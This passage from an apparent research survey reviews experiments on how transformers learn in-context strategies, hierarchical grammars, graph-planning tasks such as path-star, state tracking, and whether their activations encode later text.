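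These changes occur between stages of training or between models, so they don't show that one finished model chooses a strategy for each input. A weighted average of the four strategies, with the same weights for every sequence, matched each model's outputs almost perfectly. Weights fitted on familiar chains also predicted how the model would do on new ones. This is good evidence that the models blend the strategies, but matching outputs can't show that the network contains four separate parts.

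Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to explain why a transformer learns one strategy rather than another. In one of their three tasks, a sequence consists of draws from one of D urns, each with its own mix of coloured balls. Recalling the urns gives a lower training loss than estimating the mix from the colours in the context, but it requires the network to store all D urns, while the estimating rule is the same for any D. Their model treats training as a trade-off between a strategy's loss and its complexity. With three fitted parameters and no access to the network's weights, it predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training almost perfectly. It also predicted that the time before a transformer switches from estimating to recalling grows faster than linearly with D. Here, too, the model's output is a weighted average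 of the two strategies' predictions.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) reproduced the four strategies in two-layer transformers with a 64-dimensional residual stream and sequences of up to 256 states. To trace each circuit in these networks, they replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the prediction changed. With minor adjustments, networks restricted to the traced connections kept much of their performance.

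The circuit that estimates transitions is the induction head described earlier. The circuit that recalls chains from their transitions is closer to hierarchical reasoning, because a slow variable, the identity of the chain, governs a faster step. Its first attention layer links each state to the one before it, and its second pools this information over the whole sequence into a representation of which chain is active. Later parts of the network use that representation to determine their response to the current state. The circuit needs both attention layers and both MLPs, so the network must have at least two layers.

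Gibson and colleagues also found two thresholds in the number of training chains. Below the first, the network goes straight to recall. Between the two, it learns to estimate and later switches to recall, and the switch takes longer as the number of chains approaches the second threshold. Above the second, it appears to keep estimating indefinitely, probably because there are too many chains to store and retrieve reliably.

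A model that estimates the next token from its context does not have to choose between a short and a long stretch of it. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) uses Markov sources in which the next token depends on several previous ones, and contexts with the same ending have related continuations. After "the old red", for example, a predictor might find few exact matches and many places where only "red" matches. According to the summary in *Learning Source Structure*, attention can give partial matches some weight, which blends predictions based on shorter and longer contexts. An experimenter who tested only very short and very long matches could easily mistake this gradual blending for switching.

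### Languages with a tree structure

The hidden causes in these experiments have at most a few levels. In a language, a word belongs to a phrase, the phrase to a clause, and so on. A standard model for this is the probabilistic context-free grammar. As *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains, it starts from a hidden symbol and keeps replacing hidden symbols according to rules with fixed probabilities, until only visible tokens are left. Here is a tiny grammar in which both options of every rule have probability 1/2:

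- S becomes P Q or Q P.
- P becomes a b or b a.
- Q becomes a a or b b.

One of its eight possible strings is a b a a, with this tree:

```
        S
      /   \
     P     Q
    / \   / \
   a   b a   a
```

After a b a, the next token must be a, because the first two tokens differ, so they came from P and the second pair must come from Q. After a a a, the next token must be b. The last token is the same in both cases, and knowing only the last two tokens leaves the odds at 50:50. To predict the next token, a model also needs to know which hidden symbol produced the first pair. In larger grammars, symbols near the top of the tree affect long stretches of text and symbols near the bottom affect only a few tokens, so the sequences have structure at several timescales.

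*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that ordinary transformers trained on such languages can closely match the grammar's true next-token probabilities. Probes found information in the hidden states that classical parsing algorithms also compute. Early layers accumulated local patterns, and later layers combined these into a compact summary for predicting the next token. In the tiny grammar, an early layer might register that a and b differ, and a later one might combine this with the third token.

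The paper also constructs a transformer by hand that parses grammars with two-way branching. Its number of layers is proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. Each merging step can halve the number of pieces, so a balanced tree over 1,024 tokens needs ten steps. The trained transformers closely resembled this construction in their predictions and internal representations. The layer-by-layer finding comes from probes, which show where information is present but not whether the prediction depends on it.

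Other constructions support similar conclusions about what a transformer could do. For grammars of fixed depth, *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs a transformer whose number of layers grows in proportion to the depth of the grammar. But *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) notes that training may fail to find a solution the architecture can express, and that experiments have documented this gap for formal languages. Deep recursion, where phrases sit inside phrases of the same kind, seems to be one difficulty. Earlier work found that transformers struggled with it, although they learned the parts of a grammar in parallel.

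Another measurement shows a less consistent pattern across layers. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, trained six-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer on a grammar of this type and scored how much each layer's attention varied with the tokens' places in the tree. In next-token predictors, the first layer scored 0.24 on new combinations of familiar rules and 0.51 on sequences in which the uneven rule frequencies occurred at a different level of the tree. The second layer scored 0.49 and 0.11 on the same two tests. In models trained to fill in masked tokens using text on both sides, the last layer scored highest, at 0.52 and 0.51.

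Liu concludes that next-token predictors extract the hierarchy in their earliest layers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the local-to-global result, because a layer can attend according to tree position while it is still collecting local patterns. The score measures attention, so two models that both score 0.51 may differ in accuracy. Specialisation rose during training before the models generalised well, but this is only a correlation. A stronger test would be to remove the specialised layer's sensitivity to tree position and check whether generalisation suffers.

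To isolate the effect of hierarchy, *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) trains identical transformers on two artificial corpora with similar token frequencies and short-range dependencies. A grammar generates one corpus, dividing each document into sections, then sentences, then subjects, verbs and objects. An n-gram source generates the other. The paper compares both transformers with OLMo-1B, an openly available language model trained on natural text.

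Induction heads appeared in the grammar-trained model after about 6,000 training steps and developed similarly to those in OLMo-1B. They never appeared in the n-gram model. By about 4,000 steps, the grammar-trained model gave nearly all its probability to tokens that the grammar allowed next, but its internal distances matched the parse tree only later. In layers 5 to 10, a probe based on those distances recovered around 90% of the tree's links.

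Rohweder and colleagues attribute these mechanisms to hierarchy, but their n-gram control can't show this for induction heads. In the n-gram source, the probabilities after any given context are the same throughout the corpus, so once a model has learned them, text before that context can't improve its predictions. The control therefore lacks both a tree and anything else worth inferring from distant context. Park and colleagues and Gibson and colleagues got induction heads from Markov chains with no tree, as long as the chain varied enough between sequences. A variable that stays fixed within a sequence and differs between sequences therefore seems to be enough. A better control would keep such a variable and remove only the tree.

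### From known sources to natural text

Researchers who know the source can calculate a model's result in advance. *Learning Source Structure* took a model trained on tokens that stand for pairs of coordinates, scrambled which token stood for which pair, and left everything else unchanged. It calculated from the source alone that a Bayesian predictor that still assumed the old pairs would have a long-run extra loss of 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's extra loss was 2.309 bits, and the Bayesian predictor's on the same sequences was 2.299. With natural text, a researcher could see that the loss was high but couldn't tell whether the model had failed to learn something or the text was unpredictable.

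The same result is a reason for caution in generalising from clean sources. The scrambled sequences were just as regular as the originals, but the model had learned the structure of its training family and kept relying on it even with a long context. Natural text doesn't come from any family that a researcher can write down. According to the paper, when a model's training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, there is no such Bayesian predictor for it to imitate. The paper also cites a study that found that language models violate a condition Bayesian predictors must satisfy.

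The outcome can also depend on details that have no obvious counterpart in a large language model. When Park and colleagues made their transformer's internal vectors four times as wide, it took 16 times as many training chains before the model estimated transitions from the context. With two states instead of ten, that strategy almost never dominated, even with 2,048 chains. When each token also recorded the latest transition, one of the recall strategies disappeared. They conclude that findings about in-context learning from one set-up should not count as universal until someone has shown that they are. The models in *Learning Source Structure* have at most 26 million parameters and 64 tokens, far fewer of both than a large language model.

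Artificial grammars also make global structure unusually useful for prediction. In the grammar above, a predictor that ignores the first pair can do no better than chance on the last token. In most of the natural passages that Vakilian and colleagues tested, nearby cues were enough, so representing a tree-like structure would improve a language model's predictions less.

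## Experiments on artificial planning and state-tracking tasks

Researchers have built tasks in which nearby cues don't help but a global strategy would work. Transformers often fail to learn these tasks, even when a fairly small transformer could in principle carry out the solution.

### Answers that no small part of the input reveals

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) introduces the cycle task. The input is a list of links that join 2n points into either one ring or two separate rings of n points each. The model has to decide whether two given points are connected. The two points are n links apart if there is one ring, and on different rings if there are two.

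When n = 4, there are eight links, and no three of them can join the two points or close a ring. In general, any n − 1 links have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so a predictor that reads only those links does no better than chance. Counting the links at each point doesn't help either, because every point has the same number.

Abbe and colleagues define a task's globality degree as the smallest k for which some k input tokens, together with the counts of all tokens, carry non-negligible information about the answer. In the cycle task, the degree is at least n. They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance only when the degree stays constant as inputs grow, and they call this obstacle the globality barrier. A plausible reason is that training improves a model in small steps, and when the degree is high, a partial solution does not improve the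 model's predictions.

In experiments by Abbe and colleagues, GPT-2-style models needed roughly exponentially more training as n grew. The smallest model, with 10 million parameters, did not learn the task at n = 7 within 100,000 steps of 512 fresh examples each. Abbe and colleagues also proved that training fails on a variant with three rings, but the proof covers only transformers whose tokens attend in both directions. Next-token predictors attend only backwards, which could make some global functions easier to learn.

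A transformer whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length can express the solution, so the barrier is in learning it through training. This barrier is also easy to overlook. On a looser version of the task, with 24 random links among 24 points, a transformer reached over 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. Further tests suggested that it relied on shortcuts, such as treating a point with many links as more likely to be connected to any other point.

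A scratchpad, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, removes the barrier if training supplies the right steps. For example, the links might include a→x, x→q and q→a, and the question might be whether a connects to t. The model writes a, x, q, a and answers no, because it has returned to the start without meeting t. At each step it only has to find the link that begins at the current point, so the globality degree falls to 3 however large the ring is. Transformers learned this version easily. Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to scratchpads whose contents receive no direct training, so extra room to write doesn't help by itself.

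The scratchpad turns one global decision into a chain of local ones, so success with it isn't evidence that the network uses a global strategy internally. The model may not learn a general procedure either. Transformers trained on six-step walks failed on 12-step walks, although the graphs had 24 points in both cases. They succeeded when the researchers hid all but the latest step, which made each step of a long walk look like one from training.

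### The path-star task

Training on correct intermediate steps can also backfire. The standard example is the path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024 and which Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, took apart in detail. Several arms of equal length lead out from a start node, as in this small case with two arms:

```
5 → 8 → 3 → 1
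5 → 2 → 7 → 4
```

The model receives the six links in random order, together with the instruction to go from 5 to 4, and has to write 5 2 7 4. The only choice is the first step, 8 or 2. Both nodes are linked to 5, so the links near the start don't show which one is correct. The model has to work back from 4 to 7, and then to 2, which is linked to 5.

During training, a next-token predictor sees the correct earlier tokens at every position, a practice called teacher forcing. It can therefore predict 7 by looking up the link that begins with 2, and 4 by looking up the link that begins with 7. Once the model has learned this lookup, those positions have almost no loss left and don't train it to work backwards. Only the first step, a single token per example, still provides a training signal for the search.

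*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the usual result, in which the model memorises the first steps of its training graphs. On a new graph, it picks a random neighbour of the start and follows that arm to the end. The path is valid, but with D arms it reaches the right target only one time in D. Researchers call the lookup shortcut the Clever Hans cheat.

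Frydenlund's eight-layer transformers failed in this way even on nine-node graphs, after training on 100 million examples. Several changes to training made small graphs learnable: hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier tokens, making the model rank the later nodes of the path as well as the next one, training on certain branching trees, and asking in some examples for a path to a node partway along an arm.

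Frydenlund argues that each change gives the model easier versions of the same search. In the example, if training hides the 2, the model can predict 7 only by going one step back from 4, which is half of the search it needs for the first step. Asking for nearer targets also made the task learnable, even though it leaves the lookup shortcut available, so the shortcut can't be the whole cause of the failure. None of the changes kept working as the graphs grew.

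A further experiment casts doubt on whether path-star measures planning. Frydenlund had models first write a scratchpad that paired the first node of each arm with its last, which requires following links but not choosing between arms. The models identified and sorted the right nodes, but learned the task in only four of 80 trials. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm, and that path-star is a poor stand-in for planning in natural language.

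*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares the mechanisms that two training methods produce on the path-star task. Two-layer transformers trained to predict two tokens ahead learned to reason backward from the target. An eight-layer model showed the same attention patterns on graphs with five arms.

The argument about shortcuts also applies to tasks that don't need a long search. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) describes a task in which a model outputs two siblings from a family graph, followed by their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first and then two of its children, so that the parent serves as a plan. But the training text always shows the first sibling before the second, so a model can learn which nodes tend to follow which without representing the parent in advance. The paper argues that next-token training favours this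 shortcut, which needs many more examples.

### Planning depth without written steps

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the lookup shortcut by asking the model only for the first node on the path. Their graphs have k branches of m nodes each, and they treat m as the number of planning steps. They used 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 branches, and each training run used graphs of one size. The model had to answer without writing any intermediate steps.

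The reported score is skill, defined as (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where k is the number of branches, because guessing is right more often when there are fewer branches. Choosing randomly among the neighbours of the start scores 0, and perfect accuracy scores 1. With two branches, for example, 75% accuracy is a skill of 0.5. A model counts as planning at depth m if its skill is clearly above chance for at least one number of branches.

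| Model | Training on the task | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | From scratch, 100,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned, 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned, 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuned, 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuned, 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned, 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None, examples in the prompt | 7 |

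The small transformer was perfect at depth 3 with up to five branches, but performed at chance at depth 4 regardless of the number of branches. Frydenlund's smallest graphs also had a depth of 4, so the two studies agree. Removing the shortcut wasn't enough to make that depth learnable.

Learning typically went through two stages. The model first learned to name any neighbour of the start, a local heuristic that raised its accuracy to 1/k. Then it either found the full algorithm and its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%, or it memorised its training graphs and its accuracy stayed at 1/k. With ten branches, the small transformer did not complete even the first stage. The fine-tuned language models always completed the first stage, and any failures came in the second. When the small transformer succeeded with three or more branches, its attention was concentrated on the path between target and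 start. This is consistent with a backward search, but attention weights alone can't confirm it.

The ceiling mostly reflects the difficulty of finding the algorithm during training. Language models trained on depths of 6, 7 or 8 never beat chance, but models trained on depth 5 stayed above chance up to depth 8. When training included written-out backward steps, models solved 20-step graphs after 20 updates. Xu and colleagues also cite Saparov and colleagues, whose small transformers handled at least 15 steps in a single pass after training on a mixture of easy and hard searches. Ordinary text contains problems of many depths, so a ceiling found by training on one depth at a time may not apply to pretraining.

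The exact depths in the table are also uncertain. At depth 5, Qwen 3-32B solved graphs with four and five branches but was at chance with two, three and ten, while GPT-4o failed only with four. Difficulty can't explain that pattern, but luck in individual training runs might, in which case more runs could increase the maximum depth. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples, and the figure for GPT-5.4 comes from prompting, because OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for that model. GPT-5.4's skill was almost perfect at depth 4 but ranged from 0.36 to 0.76 at depth 6, so its figure of seven steps is the limit of detectable performance.

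### Paths computed before the decision

A model can also choose a good first step without tracing the path when it decides. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, tested for this in a three-layer transformer. They trained it to output the best next action, given its current position and a record of exploratory moves through an unfamiliar maze, including any rewards found. This is called in-context reinforcement learning because the model adapts to each new maze from the record alone, with no change to its weights. Some mazes were 5 × 5 grids, where the transformer performed almost as well as possible after a single reward in the record. Others were branching trees, with 127 positions in the test mazes.

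To plan a path at decision time, the transformer would need to retrieve the positions between its own and the goal. Fang and Rajan estimated how much each remembered move affected the decision. Moves near the current position and near the goal mattered, but those in between had little or no effect. The transformer still chose correctly even when the researchers prevented the current position from attending to any move that involved a given state along the path. They conclude that it was not planning a path at decision time.

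The transformer seemed to solve the grids by working out coordinates. By the second layer, linear probes could read the current position and the direction of the goal. The transformer often took shortcuts through places that did not appear in the record. In the test trees, only six positions require moving down to a left or right branch, and these lie on the route from the root to the reward. The transformer appeared to tag remembered moves on that route while it processed the record, and the tags spread outwards from the reward. To choose a move, it checked whether its current position had such a tag. If there was no tag, it moved up towards the root.

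The last step in the tree mazes is a local lookup, but its result depends on information that earlier layers gathered from the whole record. Evidence against planning at the final token therefore does not show that the model uses a local strategy throughout. Fang and Rajan analysed the best of five training runs and supplied the optimal action for each maze during training, so the study shows what a transformer can learn under fairly generous supervision.

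### Combining steps in a tree

Tracking a changing state also requires the whole input, and here transformers do learn a global strategy. If someone repeatedly rearranges three cups, their final order depends on every move, so it can't be worked out from the last few moves alone. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of 100 such rearrangements of three or five objects. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small, openly available language model.

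Simulating the moves one at a time would take about one layer per move. The models learned a method that needs fewer layers, which works because neighbouring moves can be merged in any grouping. One layer merges pairs of moves into single rearrangements, the next merges pairs of those into rearrangements that cover four moves, and so on, so seven rounds are enough for 100 moves. This method, called an associative scan, forms a tree in which deeper layers summarise longer stretches of the sequence.

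Some models learned a different algorithm for the same task. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and knowing whether the total is even or odd (its parity) rules out half of the possible final orders. With three cups that start in the order ABC, an odd total leaves only BAC, ACB and CBA. These models computed the parity in their early layers and then used a scan to choose among the remaining orders.

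To tell the two algorithms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first move of a sequence and then restored the original activations for the first t positions at one layer. In an associative scan, information about the first move travels towards the end of the sequence through the layers, so the number of positions that must be restored to recover the original answer grows exponentially with depth. Some models showed this pattern. Others had an additional region in the middle layers where restoring the activations produced answers with the wrong parity, as expected from the second algorithm. Probes sorted the models into the same two groups. Li and colleagues caution that these signatures are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model uses it, since a different mechanism could produce them too.

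Training probably explains much of the contrast with the cycle and path-star tasks. Li and colleagues trained their models to give the correct order after every move, so each sequence contained problems of one move, two moves and so on up to 100. A model that could merge two moves already got some answers right, and could build on that. The result is good evidence that transformers can learn to combine information over several timescales. It isn't hierarchical reasoning in the full sense, because the model only has to work out the result of moves it is given, and no slow variable or plan governs those moves.

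### Subgoals in models of agents' behaviour

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained sequence models to predict what simulated agents would do next. The agents moved through a grid world or controlled each joint of a four-legged robot, "the ant", to visit coloured locations in a particular order. The data contained the agents' observations and actions but not their goals. They used a transformer for the grid world and a state-space model for the ant, which carries a running internal state forward instead of attending to earlier positions.

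The current subgoal, such as reaching a certain colour, is a slow variable that governs many individual movements. Linear probes on the transformer recovered it with growing confidence as an agent's behaviour revealed where it was heading. To test whether this subgoal information could direct behaviour, the researchers trained a controller for each subgoal. At every time step, a controller changes the activation e at one layer to e + Ue, where U is a learned matrix. With a controller active near the middle layers, the model produced all the movements needed to reach that subgoal. When the researchers activated several controllers in turn, the model completed longer tasks with subgoals in orders that did not occur in training.

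In that experiment, the researchers used the true subgoals to train the controllers and to decide when to apply each one. They then added a second network, the metacontroller, which learned to produce controllers without labels. It kept each controller active until a learned gate opened and switched to the next. The gate opened almost exactly when the agents changed subgoals. During this stage, the metacontroller had access to the whole sequence, including future steps. For new tasks, the researchers replaced the part that used future steps with one that used only past steps, and trained the new part by reinforcement learning.

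The sequence model had therefore learned to infer an agent's subgoal and to produce the movements that achieve a subgoal. The added controllers selected a subgoal, held it over many steps and determined when to switch to the next. Without them, the sequence model completed the new tasks about once in a million attempts, too rarely for standard reinforcement learning to work. It mostly reproduced action sequences from its training data and did not combine subgoals in new ways.

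This supports the claim that next-step prediction can produce a slow variable and a lasting response to it, but it doesn't show that the sequence model makes new plans. The metacontroller depended on what the sequence model had already learned. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the two together, in most settings the gate opened only once, at the start, and the later reinforcement learning failed.

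### What decides the outcome

Supervision makes the clearest difference in these experiments. Models tend to find a global strategy when training also rewards parts of it, or easier versions of the same problem. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that standard next-token transformers can learn path-star with perfect accuracy, and that they do so much faster when the loss covers the description of the graph as well as the answer. Most path-star experiments train only on the answer. Pretraining on text is more like the faster version, since every token in a document counts towards the loss. The paper does not establish the reason for the speed-up.

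The supply of data also matters, because a model can memorise its training examples instead of learning the algorithm. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that path-star is harder with a fixed set of 200,000 graphs than with fresh graphs in every batch. Frydenlund got a similar result with the method of asking for nearer targets, which succeeded in only three of 20 trials with a fixed dataset, a larger set of node names and the question placed after the graph, as in the original design. A researcher who ran one or two trials would probably have concluded that the method doesn't work.

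Adding layers helps only if the model learns to use them. In *Learning Source Structure*, eight-layer transformers learned a hidden pairing that two-layer ones missed. But when Xu and colleagues gave their small transformer 16 or 32 layers instead of eight, it still failed at depth 4. An associative scan over that distance needs only a few layers, so the network had enough layers to implement one but did not learn to.

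When two strategies both work, which one a model learns can also depend on chance. In the state-tracking experiments, changing only the order of the training data could lead a model to learn the parity algorithm instead of the associative one. Model size had little effect on which algorithm was learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity algorithm otherwise. The difference matters because the associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

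Earlier training on a different task could determine which algorithm a model learned. Li and colleagues first trained new models to predict the next token in artificial documents, each with its own mixture of four topics that favoured certain rearrangements. All of these models later learned the associative algorithm. Training on random sequences beforehand did not change the proportion of models that learned each algorithm, so the effect seems to come from the structure of the documents.

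## Probing language models for information about later text

Researchers have found that the activations of models trained on ordinary text contain information about later text, from the next word to several events ahead in a story. It is harder to work out why the information is there.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why a model's internal states contain information about later text. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will help at a later one, even if it is useless for the current prediction. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and the results also turn out to be useful later. For example, recognising that a text is a crime story helps predict both the next word and a word 50 tokens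 later.

Ordinary training allows both, since it also rewards computations that help at later positions. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ denotes the weights as used at position i, ordinary training uses the sum of the gradients ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all i ≤ j. Myopic training keeps only the terms with i = j. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but its training never rewards a computation for helping at a later one. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. If the gap is close to zero, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

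To check that transformers can learn pre-caching, Wu and colleagues built a task that needs it. At each position n, the model sees a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct output is xₙ. If it is on, the correct output is sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀). A small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute sin(10xₙ) at each position n, where it has no use yet, and add up the previous ten values when the switch is on.

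Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to compute sin(10xₙ) anyway, even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the sines are never needed. Their loss, divided by p, was between 0.003 and 0.096, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for myopic transformers and 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) at position n after the first layer. The probes could not have computed it from xₙ themselves, because the two have almost no linear relationship.

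Wu and colleagues got a different result with language when they trained models with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design on 64-token passages. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier positions. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They also trained a model to predict only the current token using the ordinary model's activations at earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model lost very little accuracy on the current token by preparing for later ones.

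In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the myopia gap grew with model size. These models had gone through ordinary pretraining before the myopic training began, so part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of adjusting to the new method. The 64-token passages are also too short to show much about long-range preparation. Pre-caching also requires less than planning does. In the sine task, the model stores an intermediate result without representing any later output.

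### A few tokens ahead

A model that has to choose between "a" and "an" needs information about the word that follows. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tests for this information with a linear map that uses the activation at the position where the model chooses the article to predict the final-layer activation one position later. The model's output layer can then turn the predicted activation into guesses at the word after the article. In late layers, the correct word was among the top five guesses about 90% of the time, far more often than in a control with random tokens. The test used only cases in which the model's top guess was right for both the article and the next word, so the 90% probably overstates how well the map works in general.

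In general text, the information fades quickly. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the token k positions ahead, and accuracy fell steadily as k increased. At eight tokens ahead, the probes were no longer clearly better than a baseline that uses only how common each token is. This was true at every layer of all three models they tested.

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a similar decline when Llama and Qwen models produced lists of random samples. But the information about later items grew as the list got longer. The R² for predicting them rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and approached 1 for Qwen. The paper interprets this as the models converging on a plan, but a longer list may instead make the remaining items easier to predict, whether or not the model has a plan.

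All of these experiments are open to the objection that predictable text makes the future decodable without any planning, as in Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that only counts in twos. A baseline of token frequencies doesn't answer this objection because it ignores the context. The random-token control in the "a" and "an" experiment is a better answer, provided that the words after the articles aren't easier to guess.

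Probes can't fully settle whether a transformer reasons hierarchically across timescales. A model computes its activations from the text so far, so they can't contain more information about later text than a perfect reader could extract from that earlier text. A good control can show that the information is easier to read from the activations than from the text, but not that the model uses it.

### Horizon and alternative continuations

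A probe might also compute some of what researchers attribute to the model. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid this by measuring mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, so they trained an auxiliary network to compress each set of activations into one of a limited number of codes, and counted how often pairs of codes occurred together. One code summarised the activations at all prompt positions below the final layer, and another summarised the final-layer activation that determines a given later token. They measured the planning horizon by how much information the two codes shared as the distance to the later token increased.

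Transformers with the design of GPT-3 Small were trained on two artificial tasks. In text from a context-free grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the other task, the model received a list of links and wrote a path of four or six nodes from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The shared information stayed high along the path. On the short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

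Each graph also contained two correct paths and a decoy, none of which shared intermediate nodes. For each problem a model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much information the prompt activations shared with the correct path it had not used, and divided this by the same measure for the decoy. For models trained on next-token prediction, the ratio was 7.6 on short paths, where accuracy was 92%, and 1.45 on long paths, where accuracy was 60%. The models therefore kept information about a correct alternative. They did not necessarily compare two plans, because a model that marked every node from which the goal could be reached would give a similar result.

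The horizon in these experiments depends on the task, and neither task uses natural language. In the grammar, the decline may simply reflect how quickly later tokens become unpredictable from the prompt. For ordinary text, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked backward, measuring how much information earlier activations shared with the next prediction. In an eight-layer model trained on web text, the most recent 16 tokens shared the most, and older blocks of tokens shared a smaller but measurable amount.

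### The next paragraph

A paragraph break is a natural place to look for larger-scale information. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) saved the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the break and tried two ways of reconstructing the next paragraph from them.

The first method, Continuation ParaScope, gives the same model a prompt containing only a paragraph break, replaces the activations at that break with the saved ones, and lets the model generate text. The second trains a linear map from the saved activations to the embedding of the next paragraph, a vector that represents its content. A decoder from a system called SONAR then turns the vector into text.

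The researchers compared each result with the original paragraph, using the cosine similarity of text embeddings. The first method scored 0.43 and the second 0.55. The model scored 0.20 with only an empty prompt and 0.50 when also given the first five tokens of the original paragraph. The claim that the activations contain information equivalent to five or more tokens of future text comes from this comparison. The comparison measures how much content the activations contain, not how far ahead it lies, since five opening words such as "The history of Mayan architecture" can reveal the subject of an entire paragraph.

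The methods mostly recovered the subject. According to a language model that scored the texts, 76% of paragraphs from the linear map were at least in a related field, compared with 43% for Continuation ParaScope and 51% when the generating model saw the first ten tokens. But only 3% of the linear map's paragraphs shared moderately specific details with the original, compared with 15% for Continuation ParaScope and 79% when the generating model saw the full preceding text.

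These baselines do little to address the objection about predictable text. The five-token and ten-token versions have no access to the preceding paragraphs, so a decoder that detected only the topic of the document so far could match them. A fairer baseline would predict the next paragraph from an embedding of the earlier text.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to showing that the model plans. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write two paragraphs on assigned, unrelated subjects, and applied Continuation ParaScope to tokens near the break. The average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The topic of the first paragraph can't explain this jump. But the second subject was already assigned, so the model only had to retrieve it when the new paragraph started, which attention can do without a plan.

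Results for whole documents were weaker. A linear map from the activations at the end of the prompt produced outlines whose subject matched the document's at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% of the outlines shared even minimal detail with it. The prompts already contained a title and a list of topics, so even the match in subject could come from the instructions.

### Events in a story

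Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test of the objection in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They had four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, then marked the main events, about 12 per story, and labelled whether each changed a character's inner state, a relationship between characters or the outside world. An event could have several labels. In a sample of 30 stories, a majority of three human annotators accepted 92% of the events.

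Linear probes predicted the labels of later events from the model's activations at the end of each event. The researchers measured the probes' average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the label's frequency for a baseline that gives every event the same score. For the next event, the probes' average precision was between 0.64 and 0.75, which is 0.19 to 0.28 above the baseline. The probes remained significantly better than the baseline for at least four events ahead, or about a third of an average story.

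Later events may be predictable from the preceding text alone, so this result doesn't by itself show that the models plan far ahead. To check, Jung and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on embeddings of the same preceding text. For the next event, predictors trained on the activations beat both main text-based predictors by 0.04 to 0.09. From the second event onwards, they had no significant advantage over both in any model. For example, a quarrel in a story makes a later change in a relationship more likely, and a text embedding seems to capture that as well as the model's activations do.

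The advantage for the next event is harder to explain in this way. Events were 344 characters apart on average, so forecasting the next few tokens probably isn't the whole explanation, although some events may follow immediately. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger text-based predictor could still close the gap.

The researchers also tested whether the direction found by a probe could change the story. In OLMo-3.1-32B, they added the direction for relationship events at the end of the prompt and at every later token. At the second-highest strength, adding the direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. Doubling the strength had larger effects but produced some repetitive stories and some with no events. In Gemma-4-31B, where the probes worked best, adding and subtracting the direction both reduced the share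 and often ruined the text.

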